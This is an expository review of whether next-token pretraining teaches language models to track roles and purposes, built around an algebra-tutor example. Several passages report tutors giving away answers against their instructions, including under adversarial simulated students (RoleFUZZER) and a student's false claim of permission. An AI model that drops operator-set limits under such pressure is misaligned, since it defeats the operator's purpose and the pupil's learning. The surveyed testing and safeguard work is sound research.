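# Whether next-token pretraining gives language models a stable grasp of roles, responsibilities and purposes in conversation

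## What next-token training is, and what tracking a role would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers begin with next-token pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of documents to assign high probability to whatever comes next. In post-training, which covers everything after that, they use example conversations, human or automated preferences, and reinforcement learning (training on a score for the model's output) to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. People then use the assistant as a tutor, a financial adviser or a job interviewer. They expect it to stay in that role through a long conversation, fulfill the role's duties, and keep serving its operator's purpose. Researchers disagree about how much of the ability to do this comes from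 the prediction objective itself.

### The prediction loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Pretraining lowers the following quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token, and $N$ is the number of positions in the average. In examples from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds about 0.693 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.605. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text.

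In a transcript of a maths lesson, a pupil asks, "Is x four?" and the tutor answers, "Try it and see." Suppose that each word is one token and that a partly trained model favours a yes or a no, so it gives "Try" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other three words 0.5. The tutor's line then has an average loss of about 1.67 per token, and more than two-thirds of the total comes from "Try", the word with which the tutor declines to confirm the answer. Anything that raises the probability of "Try" lowers the loss. The model might give it a higher probability because the phrase followed many similar questions in training, or because the model has learned that the speaker is a tutor who wants the pupil to check. The loss formula does not distinguish between these explanations. It also counts the pupil's words in the same way as the tutor's, and does not mark either speaker as the model.

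During training, the whole transcript already exists, so the model predicts each token from the true text before it, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model put nearly all its probability on "Yes", its next prediction would still be based on the true word, "Try". In use, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the result. If it draws "Yes", that word stays in the text, and every later reply continues a lesson in which the tutor has confirmed the answer.

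*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes training on recorded text from generating new text, because the two can fail for different reasons. The familiar worry is that errors accumulate during generation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is about 0.87. This calculation assumes that only one text is correct, which is never true of a tutor's reply, so it doesn't estimate how soon a tutor would leave its role. Still, a low loss on recorded lessons is weak evidence about how the model would conduct its own.

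### From a stream of text to a chat

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

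An assistant also needs to separate its own words from everyone else's, but its input is still one stream of tokens. Chat software therefore stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label, and a chat template turns the list into a single sequence with special marker tokens around each message. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the common labels as system for instructions on how the model should act, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's. OpenAI (2024), describing its own message format, adds a tool label for the output of programs and specifies that the application, never the model, sets the role label. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A deployed chat model therefore gets the information about whose turn it is from the format.

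Base models have to learn this convention. Lambert describes an exercise with a small base model, OLMo 2 1B. At first it rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of training on example conversations, it answers concisely and stops.

That kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the pretraining loss but usually applies a mask. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to handle images with code, writes it out:

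$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for tokens from the user or a tool, and $x$ is the surrounding dialogue. The pupil's words stay in the input, but the model no longer learns to produce them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does the same in its fine-tuning stage and also masks the system prompt. The model is therefore never trained there to predict a sentence such as "you are a tutor", which affects training only through the replies that follow it.

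*CoDAE* (2025), a project that fine-tuned models as tutors, found that without proper masking the model occasionally imitated the student's messages instead of giving guidance. Lambert explains that some recipes count the loss on every assistant turn and others only on the last. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reverses the mask and trains on the user's turns, because its aim is a model that plays the user.

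### Role, responsibility and purpose

Suppose a school sets up a model as an algebra tutor. The school instructs it once, at the start of the conversation, to lead the pupil to the answer without giving it away. The lesson lasts forty turns.

Real deployments come close to this. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), the prompt for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash described a Socratic tutor, supplied the correct answer, and added, "Do not give the answer directly yet". But ordinary code checked each equation and chose the instructions for the next reply. After six replies without success, the code instructed the tutor to state the answer, and the chat ended after eight replies at most. Unlike the forty-turn tutor, the model never had to keep track of the stage the lesson had reached.

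A tutor has a practical reason to hold back the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly a thousand secondary-school students. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those with an unrestricted one did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. Adding Socratic guardrails to the chatbot kept the gain in practice and removed the loss in the exam. Pisan calls the tutor's predicament "refusal-under-knowledge", because the model has the answer and the pupil can see that it does, yet it must hold back while still being useful.

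"Role" has three senses in this example. The tutor's conversational role is assistant, its position in the chat format. Its assigned role is tutor, the part its instructions give it. It also has an institutional role, because a school attaches duties, permissions and limits to that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* defines such roles by their tasks and the rules for carrying out those tasks, and adds that they often have different degrees of authority.

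Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) make this precise enough to test in *RoleFUZZER*, a method for finding user behaviours that lead a model to break its role. They write a role specification as a triple $S = (\rho, \mathcal{P}, \kappa)$, where $\rho$ describes the role, $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of principles and $\kappa$ is the situation. Their tutor has four principles, based on the code of ethics of the NEA, an American teachers' union: academic integrity, confidentiality, a bounded teaching role, and attention to individual differences. Each principle comes with criteria for a clear breach, a partial violation and full adherence. For academic integrity, handing over the complete solution is a clear breach, while giving hints or asking Socratic questions counts as adherence.

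A responsibility is something a participant is answerable for in the conversation, because of a role or a promise. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes the role-based kind from the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who holds that obligations attach to the positions people occupy and need no contract. The algebra tutor must leave the graded work to the pupil because it is the tutor. If it says at turn six that it will come back to a sign error once the fractions are done, that promise gives it a second responsibility.

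The tests below can leave open whether a model can owe anyone anything in the moral sense, but they need a written standard. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) tie honest conduct to giving others reason to trust that one will cooperate in the purpose of a shared activity. They warn that the social role of AI systems is so loosely specified that it is unclear which norms of honesty apply.

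Purpose is the goal that a conversation serves. Grosz and Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986) gave the classic computational account. A discourse has an overall purpose, which is the intention that explains why the participants are having it, and each segment has a smaller purpose that contributes to the overall one. For the tutor, the purpose of a segment might be to get the pupil to notice that both sides need dividing by three. The purpose of the whole lesson is for the pupil to learn to solve such equations alone. The instructions may state that purpose only once, but the tutor has to pursue it as much in turn thirty-five as in turn one.

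### How a good reply can belong to a failed lesson

All three can fail while every reply reads well. *Interaction Readiness* (Venkatesh, 2026) documents such a failure of role. Venkatesh hand-scored fifty of the 937 conversations in StudyChat, a public dataset of university students using an AI system during a course. One student, who had to write a short personal response to a documentary, offered a few notes and asked the system to write the piece. It produced a polished text that was ready to submit and contained nothing false or unsafe, whereas a tutor would have helped the student to draft it. Across the sample, the system overstepped or misjudged what a tutor may do more often than it got this right. However, its operators had apparently told it only to be a "helpful assistant", so the case shows what a failure of role looks like but is not evidence that a model dropped a role it had.

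A speaker can neglect a responsibility even when no single message shows it. For example, the algebra tutor might promise to return to the sign error, then answer the pupil's other questions clearly and correctly until the lesson ends, without ever returning to it. A reader who grades the replies one at a time will miss the broken promise.

A tutor can fail its purpose through a series of hints that each give away slightly more than the last. Pisan's system ranks help on eight levels, from encouragement through a leading question and a worked example on a different problem up to the full solution. A tutor can stay below the top level in every reply and still, by turn thirty, have supplied the whole answer in pieces to a pupil who has reasoned out none of it. Pisan met a related problem in testing. After the developers dealt with blatant leaks of solutions, the tutor was naming the exact bug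 in a student's code, and after they fixed that, it was citing too many general facts.

### Four tests of stable tracking

Stable tracking must therefore mean more than producing suitable replies. It has four tests, and a model may pass some and fail others.

*Representation* concerns whether the model's internal activity carries the information that it is the tutor and should withhold the answer. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains what the results can show. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information correlated with the fact, though the probe may be detecting a stand-in, such as the number of question marks in the tutor's lines. If every attempted probe fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

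*Action.* A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for this by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the predictions changed. It found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property. A cruder check for the tutor, which needs no access to the activations, is to reverse its instruction, telling it to give the answer at once, and see whether its replies change to match.

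Persistence means that the tutor behaves at turn forty as it did at turn two. A fair test has to compare later turns with early ones, because otherwise a model that never took on the role could be mistaken for one that gradually drifted from it. Ghate and colleagues found a clear breach of academic integrity in 83.6% of eight-turn conversations with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as the tutor. The figure is high partly because the simulated students were designed with goals that put pressure on the rules. Most clear breaches across their experiments came early. The result is therefore good evidence that the role gives way under pressure, but almost no evidence about the effect of conversation length.

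A model that tracks its role should keep to it when cues in the conversation point the other way. The pupil may write like a fellow teacher, paste in a page of worked solutions, or claim, as one of Pisan's scripted students does, that a teaching assistant has said it is fine. A model that infers its role from the tone of the last few messages will do well in ordinary lessons but fail in these cases. Pisan uses safeguards instead of relying on the model to resist such cues. Ordinary code, which doesn't read the student's words, limits how much help the tutor can give on each turn, a detector strips out solution code, and a second model checks risky replies. The tutor met all its acceptance criteria, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much of the tracking the language model did.

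If a model passed all four tests, there would be three competing explanations of where its ability came from. The first is that next-token prediction mainly rewards local patterns in text, so a model can predict very well with only a weak grasp of roles and purposes. The second is that predicting dialogue well requires inferring who is speaking and what they want, so pretraining already teaches much of the ability. The third is that pretraining produces a model that can continue in almost any character's voice, and post-training creates a stable role.

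## The case that prediction rewards local patterns more than purposes

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, argue that next-token prediction favours short-term likelihood over long-range coherence, so that a model writes "without a representation of, or commitment to, a global plan". They add that the model works in pieces of words, whereas people organise what they say into ideas and stretches of discourse. On this view, an algebra tutor's purpose applies to the whole lesson, and training that scores one token at a time does little to teach it.

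One argument for the position is that little of the loss depends on roles and purposes. The other concerns what teacher forcing leads a model to learn.

### How little of the loss depends on a role

Take an invented case. Two models predict the transcript of a forty-turn algebra lesson that runs to 4,000 tokens. They are identical, except that one makes no use of the fact that the speaker is a tutor who withholds answers. Suppose this fact decides only eight tokens, or one in 500, such as "Try" in "Try it and see", and that the role-blind model loses 3 nats on each. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a loss of 3 nats means giving the true token about a twentieth of the probability that the better model gives it, say 0.03 instead of 0.6. The average loss then differs by

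$$\frac{1}{500}\times 3 = 0.006$$

nats per token. If the average loss is about 2, that is 0.3% of it. Yet at those eight tokens the tutor either keeps its role or hands over the answer. The loss formula gives them no more weight than eight commas.

A model can lower its loss in simpler ways than by learning the purposes of a conversation. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to account for the probabilities that models give to words using three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. They examined 1,418 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The three quantities explained the most variance in these probabilities early in training, when they reached 86% to 98%, depending on the model.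 They never explained less than half after roughly the first hundred steps.

The test words came from single sentences, which can include little about roles, and a correlation doesn't show how a model arrives at its probabilities. The correlation also fell most for the largest models, at the stage of training when they were pulling ahead of smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Models learn local statistics first, and these stay important, but they explain less of what larger models predict.

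In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave three long-context models six books of more than 64,000 tokens each and varied how much of the preceding text the models could see. For one of them, Yi-6B-200K, increasing the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the average loss by about 4%, from 2.105 to 2.015. (Hu and colleagues call these figures perplexity, which is normally the exponential of the average loss. Their formula has no exponential, so the figures are losses per token, in nats if the logarithm is natural.) The last doubling of context lowered the loss by 0.009, which is not far from the invented figure for the increase in loss from ignoring the tutor's role.

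Some of that gain seems to come from repetition. Predictions of a token improved more when the added text contained more copies of the five-token sequence ending in that token, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53 across models and context lengths. A novel that keeps repeating a character's full name would produce such a gain even in a model with no grasp of what the character wants. Longer contexts also made the models more confident when their top guess was wrong, and Hu and colleagues suspect that growing confidence explains part of the fall in loss.

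In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, then looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that still produced the same prediction. For 75% to 80% of these tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough. The skew towards short contexts appeared in meeting transcripts as well as in government reports and book chapters. Vakilian and colleagues conclude that standard training objectives lean towards short-range dependencies.

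The sample favours the conclusion that short contexts suffice, because it includes only tokens that passed a confidence test. A token such as "Try", which appears where several continuations are reasonable, would seldom pass. Short contexts sufficed less often when the comparison used the model's whole set of probabilities instead of its top guess. Under a strict criterion, many tokens in the shorter documents needed nearly the full text.

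The last few exchanges of an algebra lesson might fit in ninety-six tokens. They usually show one speaker asking guiding questions and the other attempting steps, so a model can predict the next guiding question without using the instruction that opened the lesson. Using the instruction lowers the loss mainly when the recent text suggests a different role, for instance after the pupil pastes in a page of worked solutions. Such moments matter most for tracking roles stably, but they are probably rare in ordinary transcripts.

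### How teacher forcing can teach a shortcut

When something accounts for only a small share of the loss, the training signal for it is weak. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task in which the model learns the wrong thing from this signal, because teacher forcing gives it part of the answer it is supposed to work out.

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms radiate from a central node. For example, a graph might have five arms of four nodes each. The model receives all the connections as a shuffled list, along with the names of the centre and the goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal, trace the only route back to the centre, and write that route in reverse.

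Teacher forcing lets the model use another method. When it has to predict the second node of the arm, the true first node is already in its input. It can find the connection that starts from that node and copy the other end, which is always correct. The same look-up works for the third and fourth nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the look-up, its loss on those three nodes is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more from them.

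That leaves the first node, which the look-up can't determine because five connections lead out from the centre. The general solution is to trace the arm back from the goal, but the model now has to learn this procedure from a single token. Suppose the procedure has three steps, with ten possible operations at each. There are then 1,000 combinations, and one with two correct steps scores no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

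The trained models failed in this way. They fitted as many as 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. The failure occurred both in Transformers (the design behind most language models), including a pretrained GPT-2, and in Mamba, which has a different design. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it was the wrong arm.

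Much of this would not show up in a token-by-token score. If a model that knows only the look-up is given the true preceding text at each step, it predicts three of the four nodes with certainty and the first with a probability of 0.2. On average, it gets 80% of the tokens right but only 20% of the paths.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch learned it. They were still predicting the next token, so the failure depends on the order of information in the text as well as on the objective. An objective that hid the earlier answer tokens also worked on some of the easier graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results on graphs of several sizes. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites earlier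 work showing that models of this type can express the solution, but leaves open whether they can learn it through teacher forcing.

Nobody knows how far this carries over to conversation. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a conjecture about novels. A writer may have to work out the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first in the text. During training, a model predicts the resolution with the true conflict and backstory already in front of it, so it can learn to write a plausible resolution without learning that the writer planned all three together. They expect such a model to introduce conflicts without planning how they will resolve, and then to force a resolution. They acknowledge that this is hard to test.

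*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler tasks, such as naming two children of the same parent and then the parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first. According to the paper, a model under next-token training learns to infer the parent from the two children already in its input and to predict the second child directly from the first, and never learns to start from the parent. A lesson is similar when the tutor's reason for an early hint becomes clear only at the end.

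Assigned roles should be easier to learn than the graph task. A school states the tutor's role before the lesson begins, so the decisive information comes before the words that depend on it, as it does when the path is reversed. The model must still use that information over a long distance and despite competition from more recent text. Purposes are closer to the original graph task, because the tutor chooses its first hint to help the pupil understand something thirty turns later. But unlike the graph task, a lesson gives partial credit. A model that represents the tutor's goal only roughly will still predict the next hint better than one that doesn't represent it at all.

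### What a weak signal can still teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan also set out the standard defence of next-token prediction. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A model that got every next-token probability right would reproduce the whole distribution of recorded conversation, including how tutors keep to their purpose. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must therefore capture the effect of a role wherever the role affects the text. The share-of-loss argument is compatible with this, because it concerns whether a real model, with limited capacity and training, reaches that loss.

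Models do learn to use distant text, even though it improves their predictions only slightly. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that the loss of well-trained models on web text kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Hu and colleagues measured loss from about that length upward and found that it continued to fall. This learning was slow, however, in a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more gradually.

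An average also makes the signal look weaker than it is. When the model gives the actual next token probability $p$, the loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. In the invented lesson, the role-blind model gives "Try" a probability of 0.03, so the push is 0.97, compared with 0.1 for an easy word with a probability of 0.9. A large training set can also contain many rare cases. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in Scheibner and colleagues' comparison, was trained on up to nine trillion tokens. If one in a thousand of those tokens came from lessons, and one in 500 lesson tokens depended on the tutor's role, the training data would have included up to 18 million role-dependent tokens.

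The role may also influence more than the few tokens the example assumes. When Hu and colleagues doubled the context, between 40% and 55% of tokens became more probable and between 35% and 46% became less so. The small average gain is the net result of many shifts in both directions. A role could likewise slightly change the probabilities of many tokens, for example by making a question mark a little more likely at the end of the tutor's sentences, or "you" a little more likely than "I". If it improved the predictions for half of all tokens by 0.02 nats each, it would lower the average loss by 0.01 nats, which is more than the eight decisive tokens do.

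Tracking roles affects only a small share of the loss, so training puts weak pressure on a model to do it, and we can expect the model to learn local regularities first. A model trained for long enough may still learn to track roles.

A model may also have the relevant information but give it too little weight. Vakilian and colleagues wrote a procedure that detects when the next token depends on distant text and raises the probability of the tokens that this text supports. It improved results on question-answering tasks without further training.

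### How far ahead next-token models compute

To serve a purpose, the tutor must both recall it and write now in a way that prepares for what comes later. Despite their criticism, Wyatt and colleagues accept that a model's internal states can anticipate the next two or three tokens.

Ordinary training makes it possible for a model to learn to prepare for later tokens. Each term of the loss scores a single token, but a Transformer predicts that token partly by reading the internal states it computed at earlier positions, so training on an error at token 50 also changes how the model processes token 10. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term pre-caching for cases where the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. They use breadcrumbs for the alternative, where whatever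 helps with the next token happens to help later as well.

To separate the two, they trained a version of GPT-2 that could read its earlier states, but errors on later tokens did not shape those states during training. Its loss was 3.40, against 3.28 for the ordinary model and 5.33 for one that saw only the current token. Breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The training sequences were only 64 tokens long, so these results provide little evidence about a whole lesson.

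In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The models still learned simple grammar without pre-caching, but it contributed to a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story. In a larger model, Gemma 2, the features most useful for predicting later tokens were not the pre-cached ones, which again supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

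Rofin and colleagues' experiment with the board game Othello is a closer parallel to a role. They trained a model on lists of moves. Predicting the next legal move requires information only about the squares that affect which moves are legal. The model learned the other squares too, though less well, partly because they would matter later and partly because it uses the same parameters at every position, including positions where those squares do matter. The tutor's duty to withhold the answer is like one of these other squares on most turns, so a model would probably represent it, but less robustly than something it needs immediately. The parallel is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since the school's instruction states the duty outright, whereas an Othello model must infer the board from all the moves so far.

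In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter test of planning. An internal representation of a coming word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the words leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model activates features for "accountant" and so writes "an" instead of "a". Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" where it was needed. The two smallest models in the family always chose "a".

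Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning across a whole line, and the evidence that language models do this is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large Qwen-3 models seldom worked back from the rhyme to choose the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports implicit planning across 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models, but this shows only that the model represents the rhyme, not that it acts on it. Hanna and Ameisen's main models had also gone through post-training, so their results can't be attributed to pretraining alone. All these studies test planning over a line of verse, which is much shorter than a lesson.

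In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoided the complication of post-training by training small models from scratch, some of them on next-token prediction alone. They measured how much a model's processing of the prompt had in common with its internal state at each generated token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the measure dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. For path-finding problems, it stayed high along the route. On the shorter routes, the measure was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as if the model were working back from the goal.

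These next-token models found a correct path 92% of the time on routes of four nodes and 60% on routes of six. The result doesn't overturn Bachmann and Nagarajan's, because each graph had two correct routes and the start and goal always carried the same labels. But it shows that how far ahead a model plans can change with the training text, even under the same objective. For conversation, much therefore depends on how often recorded dialogue contains words that a model can predict well only by working out who is speaking and what they want.

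## The case that good prediction requires inferring who is speaking and why

People's beliefs and aims affect much of what they write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines a text that has just described rutabagas as sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so ordinary knowledge of vegetables is little help in predicting the next sentence. To predict it well, a model needs to infer what else such a writer would believe. Similarly, a model that infers a tutor's aim in saying "Try it and see" can better predict the rest of the lesson.

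On this view, pretraining teaches a model about speakers because knowing who is speaking and why helps it predict their words. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the argument to forum discussions, where the next post depends on the participants' goals and temperaments. They add that post-training then refines one of the characters the model has learned to simulate.

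### Prediction as a mixture of speakers

Let $c$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the next utterance, and $z$ a possible speaker, including that speaker's beliefs, mood and goals. The rules of probability then give

$$p(u\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(u\mid c,z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the speaker is $z$, given the conversation. The second is the probability that $z$ would say $u$ at this point. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe base models with this formula, replacing the sum with an integral. They take from Andreas the idea that a model comes to represent the speaker's state as a by-product of next-token training.

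Suppose a strict tutor would give away the answer in 5% of replies at this point, and an easygoing friend in 80%. If the conversation makes it 90% likely that the speaker is the tutor, the probability of a giveaway is $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.8=0.125$. Once the speaker has replied, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each candidate:

$$p(z\mid c,u)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,p(u\mid c,z)}{p(u\mid c)}$$

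Both formulas describe only what an ideal predictor's output must reflect. They hold for any set of probabilities, so we can't infer from them that a network contains anything like a list of speakers. Whether real models represent the speaker has to be tested empirically.

### Signs that models infer the writer

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, including their contradictions. Each article has one author and no label giving the author's kind. After a small network had trained on 10,000 of these articles, a linear probe of its internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from the average internal state for A-type articles made it generate A-type statements 89% of the time. So the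 network represented the author's kind and used that representation to generate text, at least in a setting with three kinds of author and no conversation.

Andreas describes a similar result with real reviews. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit's value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

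Current models can even name the writer of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. It correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the pretraining data, which suggests that the model learns to link style to person during pretraining. But accuracy also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering, and these were post-trained models responding to a direct question. Naming a writer on request doesn't show that a model lets an inferred role govern every reply.

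Strangers in a conversation are harder to tell apart than writers who have published a lot. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra estimated the number of participants in each of 120 transcripts with turn breaks but no speaker labels. Its count was exact for about 34% of them and within one for 72%.

### Why a predictor keeps more than the next word needs

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains why an ideal predictor would keep track of a tutor's duty to withhold the answer, even though that duty seldom affects the next word. Two conversations may lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, a tutor and a friend might open with the same greeting. A predictor that treated the two conversations as equivalent from then on would predict worse once they diverged. It can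 safely treat two histories as equivalent only if they imply the same probabilities for everything that follows.

The summary of the past that results is a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for updating it as

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ lists the current probabilities of the source's hidden states. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another while producing token $x$. Multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ gives the total, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This update is Bayes' rule for a source whose state can change, as when a tutor moves from explaining to checking.

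Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers on artificial sources whose hidden states they knew. One source produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. The first bit does not help predict the second, but a predictor needs it for the third. Distances between the model's internal representations closely matched distances between an ideal predictor's beliefs about the source's hidden state ($R^2=0.95$), and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). The model had kept information it did not need yet, much as the Othello model of Rofin and colleagues represented squares that did not yet matter.

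Pretraining text comes from many sources, and predicting a document partly involves working out which source produced it. Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset in which some sequences are about Harry Potter and others about Willy Wonka, so a sequence's early words indicate which kind it is. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same reasoning to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model infers the hidden theme that the examples share, because inferring themes helped it predict long, coherent documents in pretraining.

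The evidence is thinner for full-sized models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without knowing in advance what they would be about. For five of 13 candidate groups of features, the combination predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups did so. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person, which is related to who is speaking but is far from a tutor's duties. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed a model's judgements of how happy or sad a story was, sentence by sentence. Linear probes could predict these judgements from the model's activations, and altering the activations shifted them. That is good evidence that the model tracked the story's mood through the text, but it is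 not direct evidence that models track speakers or their purposes.

### Base models as stand-ins for people

If pretraining teaches a mixture of speakers, a base model should imitate a human participant better than a post-trained model does, because post-training concentrates on a single voice. Kang and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of base and post-trained models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model received a real conversation that stopped just before a person's turn, and wrote eight versions of that turn. The base models continued the transcript from the speaker's label, while the post-trained models were instructed to continue as the user.

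Base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of a person's intentions in a long conversation, so Kang and colleagues also tried a tandem method. The base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The table gives results for Mistral-Small-24B, with Qwen3-14B choosing the replies in the tandem method. The score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the generated replies as a set resemble the human ones.

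| Conversations | Contexts | Base | Post-trained | Tandem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit threads | 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| WildChat (people with chatbots) | 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat (people with chatbots) | 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ (booking and tourist information) | 807 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 306 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The base models' lead was clearest in open conversation, but on MultiWOZ the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher than its base model, 0.75 against 0.71. The tandem's large gain on MultiWOZ also depended on which models were paired. When Qwen3-14B chose among replies from its own base model, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

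Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, gave a more consistent result. In every pair with published figures, on all five sets of conversations, the base model had lower perplexity, meaning better prediction, on the human's actual words than its post-trained counterpart did. On Reddit, the Qwen2.5-14B base model had a perplexity of 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own. The post-trained version had a perplexity of 32.2 on human replies and 2.8 on its own, so it predicted its own style very well but human replies poorly.

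For example, in the trip-planning conversations, each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences. When the other party opened by asking how the traveller was, the person and the base model said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately brought up outdoor seating and Covid precautions. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

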